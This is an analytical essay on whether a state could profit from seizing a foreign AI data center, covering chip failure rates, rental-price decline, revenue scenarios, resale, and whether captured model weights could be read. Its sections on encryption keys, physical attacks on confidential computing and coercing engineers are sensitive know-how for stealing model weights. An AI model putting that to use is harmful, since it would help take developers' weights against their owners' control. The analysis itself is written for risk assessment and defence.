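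Epoch AI puts the cost of the first 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE at $7.6 billion. The Commerce Department's rule values Emirati direct investment in the United States at over $1 trillion. Even if that figure were ten times too high and Washington froze only a tenth of the actual investment, the UAE would lose the use of $10 billion, more than those 200 megawatts cost. The purchase price alone can't justify a seizure for a country this rich, so the head start gained from it would have to be worth a great deal.

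Seizing the data center might be worthwhile only in a crisis, because Washington could revoke the state's right to buy chips in the same dispute that made seizure tempting. The state would then have only the chips it already owned, rather than access to anything Nvidia would sell. That gives the government a reason to buy early, and each chip it installs before the crisis makes a captured one less valuable.

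The rule also increases the amount of hardware the UAE could potentially seize. Epoch AI mentions reported agreements under which G42, Oracle or both could acquire 100,000 chips a year. At 35,000 chips per 100 megawatts, it would take about three and a half years to fill a gigawatt at that pace. OpenAI, Oracle and the other listed companies can now bring in as many chips as they can get, so the UAE could end up with both a higher baseline and much more foreign hardware in the country.

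### The strikes on Amazon and the plan to disperse

Iran's attacks on Amazon's data centers show how quickly damage can make a site not worth seizing. In March 2026, Iran damaged three Amazon sites, two in the UAE and one in Bahrain. In July, after a ceasefire collapsed, Iranian missiles hit Amazon's sites in Bahrain again. Reuters found in September that Amazon's cloud services in the region were still disrupted. The length of that disruption is a poor guide to how long an undamaged site would take to restart after a takeover, since Amazon may have seen little point in repairing buildings that Iran was still attacking. But Amazon had its own engineers and spare parts and the legal right to order more, while a state that damaged a site during a seizure would have none of these advantages.

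In April Iran's armed forces released a video threatening Stargate UAE, with a map that placed it near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops. Two people familiar with the matter confirmed the location to Reuters.

In September 2026 Reuters reported, citing six people familiar with the matter, that the UAE was revising the plan for a single campus of about 26 square kilometres. Four of them said the project would probably become a network of data centers across the country. Officials were also considering underground halls, interceptors against drones and missiles, electronic jamming, and extra backup power and cooling. The first phase was expected to stay where it was, with modifications. Reuters couldn't establish how close the government was to a final plan, and G42 said work was progressing as planned.

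At the computing power per gigawatt that Epoch AI projects for early 2028, a 5-gigawatt campus would hold about ten million H100-equivalents. If the government goes ahead with dispersal and keeps only the first phase in one place, the largest site would hold about two million. Dispersal would protect the project much better against a missile or an invading army than against the UAE itself, whose police could enter every site on the same morning. Running several sites after a seizure would still take more people who can operate a data center, in a country that already recruits most of its AI specialists from abroad. The scattered chips would also be less useful for training one large model, though nearly as good for inference.

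The other protections could help a government that seized a site. Interceptors and thick concrete work as well against a rival power trying to destroy captured machines as they do against Iran. Extra generators and cooling equipment would make the site easier to run under an embargo.

The war may also keep the number of machines on site from growing. An analysis in Just Security modelled a six-month construction delay, a 10% rise in building costs excluding computers, and annual war insurance at 0.5% of capital spending. Those assumptions, described there as relatively conservative, pushed the likely return on a data center in the UAE below that of one in the United States. American operators therefore have a commercial reason to put fewer machines there, whatever they think of the risk of seizure.

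### What outsiders can't see

Almost every number above comes from a company with a commercial interest, a government that has a deal to defend, or an estimate based on satellite images. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* recommends satellite images as an independent check because permits and company publications aren't reliable enough alone. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* describes a database that combines satellite images with permits and other public sources to estimate a site's power, computing capacity and construction schedule.

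Images are good evidence that a building exists and fairly good evidence of how much power it can use. Analysts have to estimate the chip count by assuming which chips are inside. Epoch AI's figures for Stargate UAE work out to about 1,265 H100-equivalents per megawatt for the first 200 megawatts and about 2,210 for the remaining 800, which presumably will hold newer chips. One hall could therefore have about 75% more computing capacity than another with the same power supply. Images also don't show who owns the chips, which is why Epoch AI's entry has the word "likely" next to G42's name.

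Export licences used to provide some of this information. They listed a buyer and a maximum quantity, but not how much was delivered. The licences for G42 and Humain also set security and reporting requirements that the Commerce Department could check. The most important buyers in the UAE no longer need to apply for licences, so outsiders will probably know less about the chips there in 2027 than they did in 2025.

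Public records show even less about model weights. A license for 35,000 chips would be the same whether the buyer planned to run a free Chinese model or OpenAI's best one. Smith said Microsoft used its chips in the UAE to give customers access to models from OpenAI, Anthropic and others, which suggests copies of some weights were in the country. He didn't say which models ran on those chips or how Microsoft protected the files. OpenAI hasn't published what it will keep in Abu Dhabi.

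The best public clue about the customers is a remark by Larry Ellison, Oracle's chairman, that the finished 1-gigawatt cluster could connect every government agency and commercial institution in the UAE to the most advanced AI models. If it is used that way, much of the customer data on site will belong to Emirati ministries and companies, and the government can already get that data in other ways. Foreign customers' data would be a bigger gain, but no company has said how many foreign customers the site will serve.

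## How much computing captured accelerators supply, and for how long

A captured accelerator loses value when it breaks and when newer chips can do the same work for less money. Engineers have published failure records for several large clusters, and rental prices are available for chips of every age. These records and prices give a rough idea of what a host state would have after one, two and three years.

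In the model of Phillips-Robins and colleagues, the 100-megawatt site from the opening section starts out earning its operator nearly $200 million a month. At their rent of $10 per GPU-hour and 70% use, that implies about 38,000 GPUs, in roughly 530 racks. Just Security gives a similar figure of 35,000 chips per 100 megawatts, while *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026), by the chip-industry research firm SemiAnalysis, gives a much higher 48,000. The estimates probably differ because the analysts set aside different amounts of power for cooling.

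SemiAnalysis' chip count and Epoch AI's projections for Stargate UAE together imply about 2.6 H100-equivalents per GPU, so the example site has about 100,000 H100-equivalents. According to Epoch AI, that would have matched the world's largest AI data center in September 2024, Colossus 1.

### How often the chips break

When thousands of GPUs work on one training job, a fault in any of them can stop the job until engineers isolate the bad server and restart from a saved copy. The best-known log of such interruptions comes from Meta's training of Llama 3 405B, an open-weight model, on 16,384 H100 GPUs. Shilov, a writer for Tom's Hardware, put the total at 419 failures in 54 days, or about one every three hours.

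*Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026) also covers a recurring Meta job on about 32,000 GPUs. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) covers 504 Nvidia B200s over 55 days, and *DumpsterCluster* (2026) covers 128 second-hand V100s, a chip from 2017, over a year. The table converts all the records to a yearly rate per GPU, assuming eight GPUs per server for the recurring Meta job.

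| Cluster | What the engineers counted | Rate per GPU per year |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 16,384 H100s | All 419 interruptions | 17% |
| Llama 3, 16,384 H100s | 220 faults in GPUs or their memory | 9% |
| Recurring Meta job, about 32,000 GPUs | 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day | 10% |
| 504 B200s | 17 failure events | 22% |
| 128 used V100s | 8 replaced parts of any kind | 6% |
| 128 used V100s | 1 replaced GPU | 1% |

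The rates differ partly because the engineers counted different things. Epoch AI's *Hardware failures won't limit AI scaling* uses one failure per 50,000 hours for an H100, which is the 17% a year in the first row. TrendForce, a market research firm, reported the 9% figure, which leaves out software bugs and network trouble. That rate comes to about 27% over three years.

Even 9% probably overstates how many chips fail permanently, because a reset fixes many faults. In the V100 cluster, 50 of 58 incidents needed no new part. The other eight required replacing five ordinary processors, two network cards and one GPU. But the team had stress-tested its used cards before installing them, and one failure among 128 chips is consistent with a true rate of up to about 4% a year.

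The records also differ on which part is weakest. Cui (2025), in *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems*, analysed two and a half years of errors on Delta, a large AI system, and found GPU memory over 30 times more reliable than the rest of the GPU. In the recurring Meta job, memory was the top cause of interruptions at 23%, while faulty GPU compute caused 7%. Compute faults were once Meta's biggest problem, but its engineers fixed some of them and learned to isolate faulty GPUs quickly.

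A cluster's failure rate therefore depends on the people running it as well as on the chips. *SIGMA* (2025), which covers a cluster of newly released accelerators, reports that availability rose from 86.3% in the first month to 98.3% in the last as the team automated its repairs. The longest uninterrupted job on 1,440 to 2,048 chips grew from 24 hours in March to 80 hours in July. A host state would start again near the lower figures, probably without the operator's repair software.

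A failed GPU can also make the rest of its server less useful. If GPUs fail independently at 9% a year, the chance that all eight in a server still work is 0.91⁸, or 47%, after one year and 10% after three. Technicians can keep the loss close to the number of failed chips by moving working GPUs out of broken servers, which would leave about 75% of the GPUs in use after three years. Otherwise, many servers will be missing at least one GPU, which matters less for inference than for training.

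Chips can last a long time with good care. The American supercomputer Summit ran over 27,000 V100s from 2018 to 2024, and Goedecke, a blogger who looked for evidence on GPU lifetimes, found no sign that its operators had to replace them all.

The most pessimistic figures are IBM's failure rates of 2 to 5% a month, cited in *ReviveMoE* (2026), a paper on recovering from hardware failures. Many of those failures needed repair by the vendor. If no failed equipment were repaired, 54 to 78% would still work after one year and 16 to 48% after three. These estimates are probably too low, since some of the IBM failures didn't need the vendor, but they give a useful lower bound for a site under embargo.

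### What an hour of GPU time sells for

The price evidence is harder to interpret because rents fell for a year and then rose. *GPU Cloud Prices Collapse* (Crosley, 2025) cites an index in which the price of renting an H100 fell from $3.06 an hour in September 2024 to $2.36 in June 2025, an annualized decline of 29%. The rent for the newer B200 fell from $3.20 to $2.80 during 2025, according to Financial Times data in TrendForce's *Why GPU Rental Prices Keep Falling*.

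Then demand for AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks by themselves, outran the supply of chips. The price of one-year H100 contracts in SemiAnalysis' index rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. Some customers renewed at the rates they had signed two or three years earlier. On a trading platform for computing time, the H100 price was $3.28 an hour in September, up 22% in a month, according to *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (정, 2026), on the Korean site inews24.

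Advertised rental prices are higher than the prices customers pay. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) compared the transaction price of $2.74 with an advertised median of $3.53 in the same month. Even so, the H100, which launched in 2022, clearly rents for more than it did a year ago, an increase few accountants would have predicted.

Comparing chips of different ages on the same day gives a steadier estimate of how fast they lose value. Sarı (2026), in *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index*, found median advertised prices in November 2026 of $1.94 for the A100, $3.92 for the H100 and $7.99 for the B200. Each generation rents for about half as much as the next, and Nvidia released them about two years apart, from 2020 to late 2024, so a GPU loses about 30% of its rental value a year relative to the newest chips. In absolute terms, prices for Sarı's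 group of chips from before 2020 fell by 22% a year between October 2024 and November 2026.

Those rates could be too low for a Blackwell captured now. Nvidia said in 2024 that it would release new chips every year instead of every two, and its next generation, Vera Rubin, has started shipping. CoreWeave, which rents out Nvidia chips, measured ten times as much AI output per megawatt from a Rubin rack as from a GB200 rack. NVIDIA's *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt* gives up to 30 times the output per megawatt of the newer GB300, pending review by SemiAnalysis. Both companies want to sell Rubin. But a customer who pays for AI output doesn't care which chip produced it, so if enough Rubins arrive to end the shortage, Blackwell rents could fall much faster than 30% a year.

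### Three years of income from the example site

Let f be the share of chips that fail each year and d the yearly fall in rent. Monthly revenue t years after the seizure is then, in millions of dollars,

R(t) = 200 × (1 − f)ᵗ × (1 − d)ᵗ

With f = 9% and d = 30%, revenue falls to $127 million a month after one year, $81 million after two and $52 million after three. Phillips-Robins and colleagues expect a similar fall, into the tens of millions, before the operator replaces the chips, which in their model happens after four years. The first row below adds up the monthly revenue, and each later row changes only the assumptions listed in it.

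| Case | Total after 1 year ($ billion) | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9% of chips fail and rents fall 30% a year | 1.9 | 3.2 | 3.9 |
| Rents don't fall | 2.3 | 4.4 | 6.3 |
| Rents fall tenfold in two years | 1.4 | 1.8 | 1.9 |
| 5% of hardware fails every month | 1.5 | 2.1 | 2.3 |
| Site stands dark for the first six months | 0.9 | 2.1 | 2.9 |
| State gets 54% of the market price and half the customers | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.1 |
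| Dark for six months, 5% monthly failures, low price, half the customers | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 |

Based on Epoch AI's cost figure for Stargate UAE, 100 megawatts of data center capacity costs about $3.8 billion. In the first case, a state that ran the site as well as its operator would take three years to collect roughly what a new site costs. In the last case, it would collect about a tenth of that amount.

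These totals do not subtract running costs. Electricity at an assumed $60 a megawatt-hour would cost up to $53 million a year, which would be minor in the first case but about two-fifths of the income in the last.

In most of the table, falling rents cost the state more than breakdowns do. If rents fall tenfold over two years instead of 30% a year, the state loses $2 billion over three years. If the failure rate is 5% a month instead of 9% a year, it loses $1.6 billion. The state can reduce failures by training technicians and stripping broken servers for parts, but it can't control how soon Nvidia releases new chips that push rents down.

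### Why a sanctioned state would earn less

Even the operator would struggle to earn $200 million a month. The $10 price is close to what companies advertise for short-term use, and most large customers pay less under long contracts. In Sarı's data, the median reserved price for a B300, which is newer than the example site's chips, was $5.02 an hour in early November 2026. At that price, 38,000 GPUs would bring in $139 million a month even if customers paid for every hour.

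A state that had just seized the site would also lose the best customers. According to SemiAnalysis, AI labs sign most of the four- to five-year contracts for 50 or 100 megawatts, and lenders finance clusters based on those contracts. Most of the biggest labs are American, so they would have legal as well as commercial reasons to stay away. Few customers of any nationality would prepay a government that had forced out the previous operator.

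That leaves short-term customers who can tolerate losing access. Cloud companies already sell spare capacity that they can take back at any moment, and Sarı found it about 46% cheaper than ordinary on-demand capacity. A seized site is unreliable for different reasons, but the same discount is a reasonable guess, so the table uses it. My weakest assumption in the table is the halved number of customers, because nobody has measured demand for seized computing.

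The shortage of computing works in the state's favour because it makes customers less selective. By March 2026, customers had already booked all the capacity due to come online until August or September. Chinese companies in particular might pay well. IntuitionLabs' *Data Center GPU Pricing 2026* (2026) cites press reports that the price of restricted Nvidia chips on a Chinese black market more than doubled between January and June.

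A government could also use the machines itself instead of selling computing to customers. The site would then be worth what the same computing would have cost from another source. Under an embargo there may be no other source, so what the machines can do is a more useful measure than what they would earn.

### What the site could run

The state would probably start with an open-weight model, since it could download one without anyone's permission. Whether it could use captured proprietary weights is a separate problem. DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model with 1.6 trillion parameters, is among the strongest open-weight models. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures how well chips serve it by replaying recorded sessions of AI agents writing code and adding agents until replies become too slow (*First results from AA-AgentPerf*, 2026).

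NVIDIA reports that a GB300 GPU supported 57.5 agents at once at 30 tokens (word fragments) a second per agent, while the older H200 supported only 1.4. If the example site's GPUs performed as well as GB300s, 38,000 of them would support about 2.2 million agents. With one copy of the model per rack, those GPUs would run about 530 copies, each serving about 4,100 agents.

Nvidia also gives a figure of 61,400 agents per megawatt, but Artificial Analysis counts only the power that the GPUs and their memory draw. By that measure, the GPUs at the 100-megawatt example site use about 36 megawatts, and the rest goes to cooling, networks and other equipment. The site would therefore support far fewer than the six million agents you would get by multiplying that figure by 100.

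A host state probably could not run 2.2 million agents. Nvidia's engineers tuned the GB300 test, while Artificial Analysis set up the H200 test and warns that the H200 may have more room to improve. The GB200 also has less memory than the GB300. A team that got a quarter of Nvidia's performance would still run about 550,000 agents.

A state that wanted very fast replies would also have to serve far fewer users. In SemiAnalysis' *Running DeepSeek V4 Pro on GB200 NVL72* (2026), each GPU processed about 55,000 tokens a second when every user received 75 a second, but only 3,000 when every user received 200.

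### What the site is enough for

The site's share of the world's computing would start small and shrink quickly. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) gives the total for January 2026. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts its growth at 2.6 times a year, which implies about 36 million by December. The largest single site has doubled in computing power every seven months since Colossus 1, which implies about 1.45 million H100-equivalents now. If both trends continue and 9% of the captured chips fail each year, the site declines as follows:

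| Time since seizure | Working H100-equivalents | Share of world AI computing | Size relative to the largest site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day one | 100,000 | 0.28% | 7% |
| One year | 91,000 | 0.10% | 2% |
| Two years | 83,000 | 0.03% | 0.5% |
| Three years | 75,000 | 0.01% | 0.15% |

Epoch AI estimates in *AI data centers* that Huawei's data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, is also seven percent as large as SpaceX's Colossus 2, the world's largest. A host state would therefore start with a site roughly comparable to one that China built with its own chips.

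Leicht describes four levels of computing that a country might aim for. The lowest is specialised inference, which is AI work that a government doesn't want to run abroad because it involves secrets, controls vital systems such as the power grid, or needs very fast replies. The example site has far more than enough computing for this. At Nvidia's rate, six racks could support over 20,000 agents. But a government could probably have bought six racks, so the seizure adds little at this level.

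Running all of a country's inference takes much more computing. At first, the site's share of world computing would equal the average share of about 23 million people, enough for a small country even if its people used AI somewhat more than average. But demand would outgrow the site. Epoch AI found that the world's capacity for running agents grew 4.6 times in a year. If domestic demand took up a tenth of the site at first and grew at that pace, it would exceed what the site could supply after about 17 months.

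The third level is training specialised models, for example for the military or on confidential data. Leicht thinks a small number of advanced chips may suit this best, and the site has plenty. Ignoring differences in efficiency, the site could repeat the 54 days of Llama 3 training in about nine. The recurring Meta job used a similar number of GPUs and spent 95 to 97% of its time on useful training, but it had Meta's engineers and automation. Whether a host state could match that would depend more on finding such staff than on the chips.

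The captured site would be too slow to train frontier models. A training run that takes a leading company 90 days on the world's largest site would take the captured site about three and a half years, even with no failures. By then, the largest site would be about 70 times bigger than today's. If the company used only a third of its site for the run, the captured site would need 14 months to match it, which is still too slow to catch up. Phillips-Robins and colleagues also describe 100 megawatts as no longer frontier-training scale, and think sites of 2 to 3 gigawatts are possible within five years.

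Leicht warns that many governments are buying 100,000 to 500,000 H100-equivalents without choosing a level to aim for, and end up with more inference capacity than they need but too little for anything more ambitious. The example site is at the bottom of that range. A state that seized it without a specific use in mind would have the same problem and would also have worse access to spare parts.

### Selling the chips or moving them abroad

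A state that couldn't use the chips might sell them. At the price KFGO reported for Humain's Blackwells, about $1 billion for 35,000, the site's GPUs would cost around $1.1 billion new. That equals the state's three-year income in the scenario with few customers and low prices, and a buyer would pay it at once.

Used chips sell for less than new ones, especially without paperwork. Hashrate Index, which tracks computing markets, reports that dealer-tested and certified H100s fetch 15 to 25 percentage points more than other used ones. *Used AI GPU Prices 2026* (Laurent, 2026) reports new 40-gigabyte A100s listed at $10,000 to $12,000 and refurbished ones at about $7,800, while a commenter on Reddit put used cards at $2,000 to $4,000. These are asking prices and anecdotes. If uncertified Blackwells sold at the same discount as the Reddit commenter's A100s, the site's whole stock would fetch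 roughly $200 million to $450 million. A buyer who can't get Blackwells legally might pay far more.

Moving them is the harder part. Standalone H100s and H200s are portable, as Brookings notes, and fit into ordinary servers, but the example site's GPUs sit on boards made for a liquid-cooled rack that weighs more than a tonne. Trucks and cargo planes can carry 530 such racks, but the buyer needs a building with liquid cooling, tens of megawatts of power and technicians who can reconnect everything. A thief who took individual boards would leave behind the switches that make 72 GPUs work together. Wafer-scale processors such as Cerebras's are even harder to resell, because few buyers have the systems and software to run them.

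The state could avoid all this by leaving the machines in place and giving a foreign partner remote access. A Chinese developer could train or run models in the captured building over the network, without anyone smuggling hardware. This would work equally well for every kind of chip. But the site would remain exposed to attack, and the partner would depend on the host state to keep the power on.

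### Lost spares, lost updates and remote disabling

Spare parts would probably run out first. Cui estimated that large clusters need 5 to 20% extra GPU capacity to absorb failures, so a host state would capture some spares along with the site. A 10% reserve would last about a year at a 9% yearly failure rate, but less than two months at IBM's worst rate of 5% a month.

Losing the vendor could cut a captured site's useful life by a quarter to a half. The hypothetical site in the opening section was worth $100 million a month to the host state, against a baseline of $40 million. If rents fall 30% a year, its value stays above the baseline for about 24 months when 9% of the hardware fails each year, 18 months when 2% fails each month, and 11 months when 5% fails each month. An embargo would probably also lower the baseline, which would lengthen the useful life without improving the site.

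Software is easier to replace than parts because it can be copied. Some of the programs that serve DeepSeek V4 Pro in these tests are open source, so anyone can download them. Firmware, the low-level code inside each device, is more of a problem. In the recurring Meta job, a growing number of storage drives failed because of a firmware bug, and usually only the manufacturer can fix such bugs. Cui found that the most failure-prone part of the GPU was its system processor, a small controller that runs Nvidia's own firmware. A state without updates would have to tolerate bugs like these or obtain the fixes through a third country.

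It is much less certain that anyone could switch the chips off from abroad. Nvidia said in 2025 that its GPUs contain no kill switch or backdoor. However, the operator's engineers often manage the machines over the network, so before losing the connection they could erase the drives, delete the management software and lock the administrator accounts. The state would then need weeks or months to rebuild the systems, as in the cases where the site is offline, but the chips would still work.

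A true remote shutdown would be worse for the state, especially if it came early. On day one it would leave the state only the buildings and the power supply. After a year, the state would have received about half of the three-year total in the first case, because the chips earn most when they are new. Cutting the network cables would block any command sent from outside, but a chip that needed regular permission to keep running would still stop. Chips with that kind of lock would make the first test, whether the state can use the asset without the operator, much harder to pass.

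## Whether captured model weights would be usable, and what they would add

A state that captured only the accelerators would probably run an open-weight model on them. A company's own weights might be more useful, but only if a copy was on the site, the state could read it, and the model was better than the available open-weight models.

### Which weights an operator keeps abroad

An accelerator generates a reply one token at a time, and every token requires calculations with the model's weights, so the weights have to be in the memory of the machines doing the work. DeepSeek V4 Pro has 1.6 trillion weights, which take up about 1.6 terabytes at one byte each. Models of this kind use only some of their weights for each token. Even if they used only a tenth, a machine fetching those weights from another country would have to move 160 gigabytes per token, or 4.8 terabytes a second at 30 tokens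 a second. A data center's outside connections normally carry far less.

An operator that serves customers from a foreign site will almost always keep complete copies of the model there. It could keep a small part of the model at home so that the rest would be useless by itself, but then every token would need a round trip between the countries. At Epoch AI's figure of 50 milliseconds each way between Texas and Tokyo, a user would get at most ten tokens a second, a third of the speed in Artificial Analysis's tests.

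OpenAI already runs models somewhere in the UAE. Its help page *Data residency and inference residency for ChatGPT* lists three regions where customers can keep ChatGPT's GPU work local: the UAE, the United States and Europe. A late-July version of the page offered the GPT-5.6 family in the UAE. In August, tbreak's *OpenAI UAE inference residency is live* cited the same help centre but reported that only GPT-5.2 was available locally. OpenAI may have changed the offer in between, or one of the sources may be wrong. Either way, the weights of at least one of OpenAI's commercial models must have been on machines in the UAE, though not necessarily those of its newest.

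Companies have less reason to send unreleased models abroad, because those models have no foreign customers. Epoch AI notes that leading companies sometimes hold back their most capable models for safety, commercial or competitive reasons. A company that thinks a model is too dangerous to sell has even more reason not to send it to another country. The U.S. government can also slow a release. In June 2026 the Trump administration reportedly asked OpenAI to stagger the release of a new model over security concerns (Fortune, 2026). The main exception would be a company so short of computing capacity at home that it trained or tested new models at a large foreign data center.

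American export licences used to include some security conditions. Microsoft's Brad Smith wrote that the company's UAE licences came with "strong cybersecurity, national security, and other technology conditions", as Middle East Eye reported. One condition restricted access to a Microsoft-run site for staff from embargoed countries or blacklisted organisations, according to War on the Rocks' *Silicon Statecraft* (2025). This condition might keep out a Chinese contractor, but it would not keep out the UAE's own police. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule would also have required a licence to send the most advanced closed weights to most countries, but the Commerce Department dropped it in May 2025.

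The July 2026 rule removed such conditions for the UAE's main buyers, and Just Security warns that weights there may become harder to protect from cyber theft. Developers now largely decide for themselves which weights to keep in the UAE.

### Encryption and the location of the keys

An operator can encrypt model weights on its drives and on the network that carries them to the site, which makes them unreadable to anyone without the key. Neither kind of encryption protects the weights while an accelerator is using them, because the calculation needs the unencrypted values.

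Confidential computing is meant to protect this stage. The processor and the accelerator hold the weights in a protected area that even the machine's administrator can't read. They also produce a signed proof, called an attestation, of which hardware and software are running. A key server checks the attestation and sends the decryption key only to machines that pass.

Whether the state could use captured weights depends mostly on where the key server is. If it is in the captured building, the state has both the encrypted weights and the key, although tamper-resistant hardware may still protect the key. If it is in the operator's home country, the operator can refuse all requests for the key as soon as it learns of the seizure.

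If the keys are held abroad and the power fails during the takeover, the readable copy of the weights is lost, because accelerator memory holds data only while it has electricity. The encrypted 1.6-terabyte file is still on the drives, but the machines can't decrypt it without getting the key from the server again. No government is known to be able to break good modern encryption by computation alone.

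If the power stays on and only the link to the operator is cut, the machines still have a readable copy of the weights. The operator can require each machine to renew its permission to run the model every few hours, so that the model stops soon after the link is cut. But then an ordinary cable fault would also cut off paying customers, and War on the Rocks lists cable cuts among the risks to Gulf sites. An operator that has promised reliable local service might therefore let its machines run for days or weeks without contact.

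Confidential computing is weakest against an attacker with physical control of the servers. It is mainly meant to protect cloud customers from hacked servers and dishonest administrators. In 2025, several academic teams showed that someone with physical access to a server could defeat the protections in Intel and AMD processors at low cost. One team, which included researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University, found that the weakness also undermined confidential computing on Nvidia GPUs, which relies on the processor's proof that the system is secure. Intel and AMD replied that these features aren't designed to stop physical attacks. The teams worked in laboratories on machines they controlled, and a state that seized a data center would also control its machines.

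These results matter most for machines that already hold the weights or can still get the key. They don't help with an encrypted file whose key never left the operator's country. An operator that fears its host should therefore rely mainly on storing keys remotely and quickly refusing to release them.

The state could also coerce people who have access, for example by detaining an engineer or pressuring a local contractor to log in. Attack Surface AI's *Closing the AI Security Gap* describes a reported breach in April 2026 in which a contractor's access let unauthorised users reach Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had released only to selected organisations. They could use the model but are not reported to have obtained its weights. An operator can reduce the risk from coercion by requiring two people in different countries to approve any export of a readable copy of the weights.

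War on the Rocks urged Washington in October 2025 to require that frontier model weights in the Gulf stay in hardware-bound enclaves, with independent attestation and logs that American auditors could review. It also warned that "sloppy key management" could let the best models leak. The proposal suggests that these protections weren't yet standard in the Gulf deals.

To run the model, the state needs readable weights, the code that defines how they fit together, and the software that serves the model to users. Both the code and the software are normally on the same machines as the weights, so a state that could read the weights would probably have everything it needs from this list.

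### What the security levels mean for a host state

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a RAND report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, defines five security levels according to which attackers each should be able to stop.

| Level | Attackers |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets |
| 3 | Cybercrime groups and insiders |
| 4 | Leading state hackers in their ordinary operations |
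| 5 | The most capable states, treating the theft as a top priority |

Attack Surface AI, an outside commentator, estimated in 2026 that frontier companies were at roughly level 3. The developers' own policies mostly describe what they will do once a model becomes dangerous enough. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a review by METR, which tests AI models, covers twelve such policies, including G42's and Microsoft's. Google DeepMind's policy recommends protections from level 2 to level 4, depending on the model's abilities, but AI Lab Watch, a critic of the companies, found no details that made the plan credible. Anthropic's 2025 policy did not require its level of protection to stop state programmes that specifically targeted the company.

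Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues published the first version of a standard for the highest security level, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, in May 2026. The requirements are so new that probably no foreign data center meets them yet.

RAND's scale also makes a seizure look harder than it is, because its levels mainly describe attackers who have to get in. A host state that has taken the site is already inside, controls the power and can arrest people. It may have worse hackers than the United States or China, but it could ask a more capable ally for help. Such a state would probably get the weights from a level 3 site if the model was still running and the operator reacted slowly. If the operator shut the machines down in time and held the keys abroad, the state would probably get nothing readable.

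### How far closed models are ahead

Several groups have measured, in months, how far the best open-weight models trail closed ones.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares models using an index that combines many test scores. It measures each open-weight model's lag as the time since a publicly available closed model first reached the same score. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score 93 days earlier. The gap was 64 days when Moonshot released the weights in November, and it will keep growing until someone releases a better open-weight model. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind.

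For each day from January 1 to May 28, 2026, Epoch AI used its own index to find the latest date on which the best closed model wasn't significantly better than the best open one. The gap averaged four months, or six if the open model's estimated score had to be strictly higher. Epoch AI thinks its method may understate the gap, because open models tend to do worse on private tests and companies don't always release their strongest models.

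Government testers have found longer gaps. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier in spring 2026, while DeepSeek's own tests implied two months. CAISI had committed to its tests in advance and included some that weren't public. It found GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June, similar overall to OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which came out six months earlier. In hacking skills, GLM-5.2 was similar to Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which came out only four months earlier.

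The British government's AI Security Institute also tested hacking skills in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* It found that leading open-weight models trailed the frontier by four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for models released in the first nine months of 2025. But in October 2026, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* put GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, six to seven months behind, so the gap in hacking skills may have stopped shrinking.

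| Measurement | Best open-weight model tested | Gap in months |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 |
| Epoch AI, January to May 2026 | Best on each day | 4, or 6 on the stricter test |
| CAISI, spring 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8 |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | 6 overall, 4 in hacking |
| AISI, mid-2026 | GLM-5.2 | 4 to 7, hacking only |
| Barry, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7, hacking only |

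A model captured on the day of its release would probably stay ahead of open-weight models for about three to eight months, and an older copy for less. If tbreak was right about the UAE in August, a state that seized the machines then would have found GPT-5.2, which an open-weight model had already matched in June. If OpenAI's July account was right, the state would have found the GPT-5.6 family, which wouldn't give it much more of an advantage now. Those models were public by late July, and no closed model reached Kimi K3.1 Pro's score on Raschka's index before September. By December, then, a free download beat both of the models that OpenAI was reported to run in the UAE over the summer, though OpenAI may have sent newer ones since.

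A lead measured in months can be large in some tasks and tiny in others. CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro against OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which came out the same week. GPT-5.5 solved 71% of a set of hard hacking challenges, and DeepSeek solved an estimated 32%. In translating software from one programming language to another, GPT-5.5 scored 78% and DeepSeek 44%. But on a set of graduate-level science questions, GPT-5.5 scored 96% and DeepSeek 90%. A state planning cyberattacks might therefore gain a lot from having GPT-5.5 instead of DeepSeek, but it would gain almost nothing if it only wanted a chatbot for its ministries.

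### A model captured with a lead of M months

If a state captures a model that open-weight developers will match in M months, the copy's lead over open models shrinks steadily from M months to zero over that time, averaging M/2 months. A customer who pays for the newest closed models stays about M months ahead of the open ones. If the value of a month of access is proportional to the lead, the captured copy has the same total value as M/2 months of paid access.

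This assumes that the state can use the copy immediately. If it takes s months to read the weights and get the machines working, the value falls to (M − s)²/2M months of paid access:

| Lead at capture | Usable at once | After one month | After three months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.5 | 0.7 | 0 |
| 5 months | 2.5 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| 8 months | 4.0 | 3.1 | 1.6 |

A delay uses up the period when the lead is largest, so with a five-month lead, a three-month delay removes more than four-fifths of the value. Claude Fable 5 gives an idea of how long the lead, M, might be for a brand-new model. Anthropic released it on June 9, 2026, and Kimi K3.1 Pro had passed it on Raschka's index by November 4, so its lead lasted less than five months.

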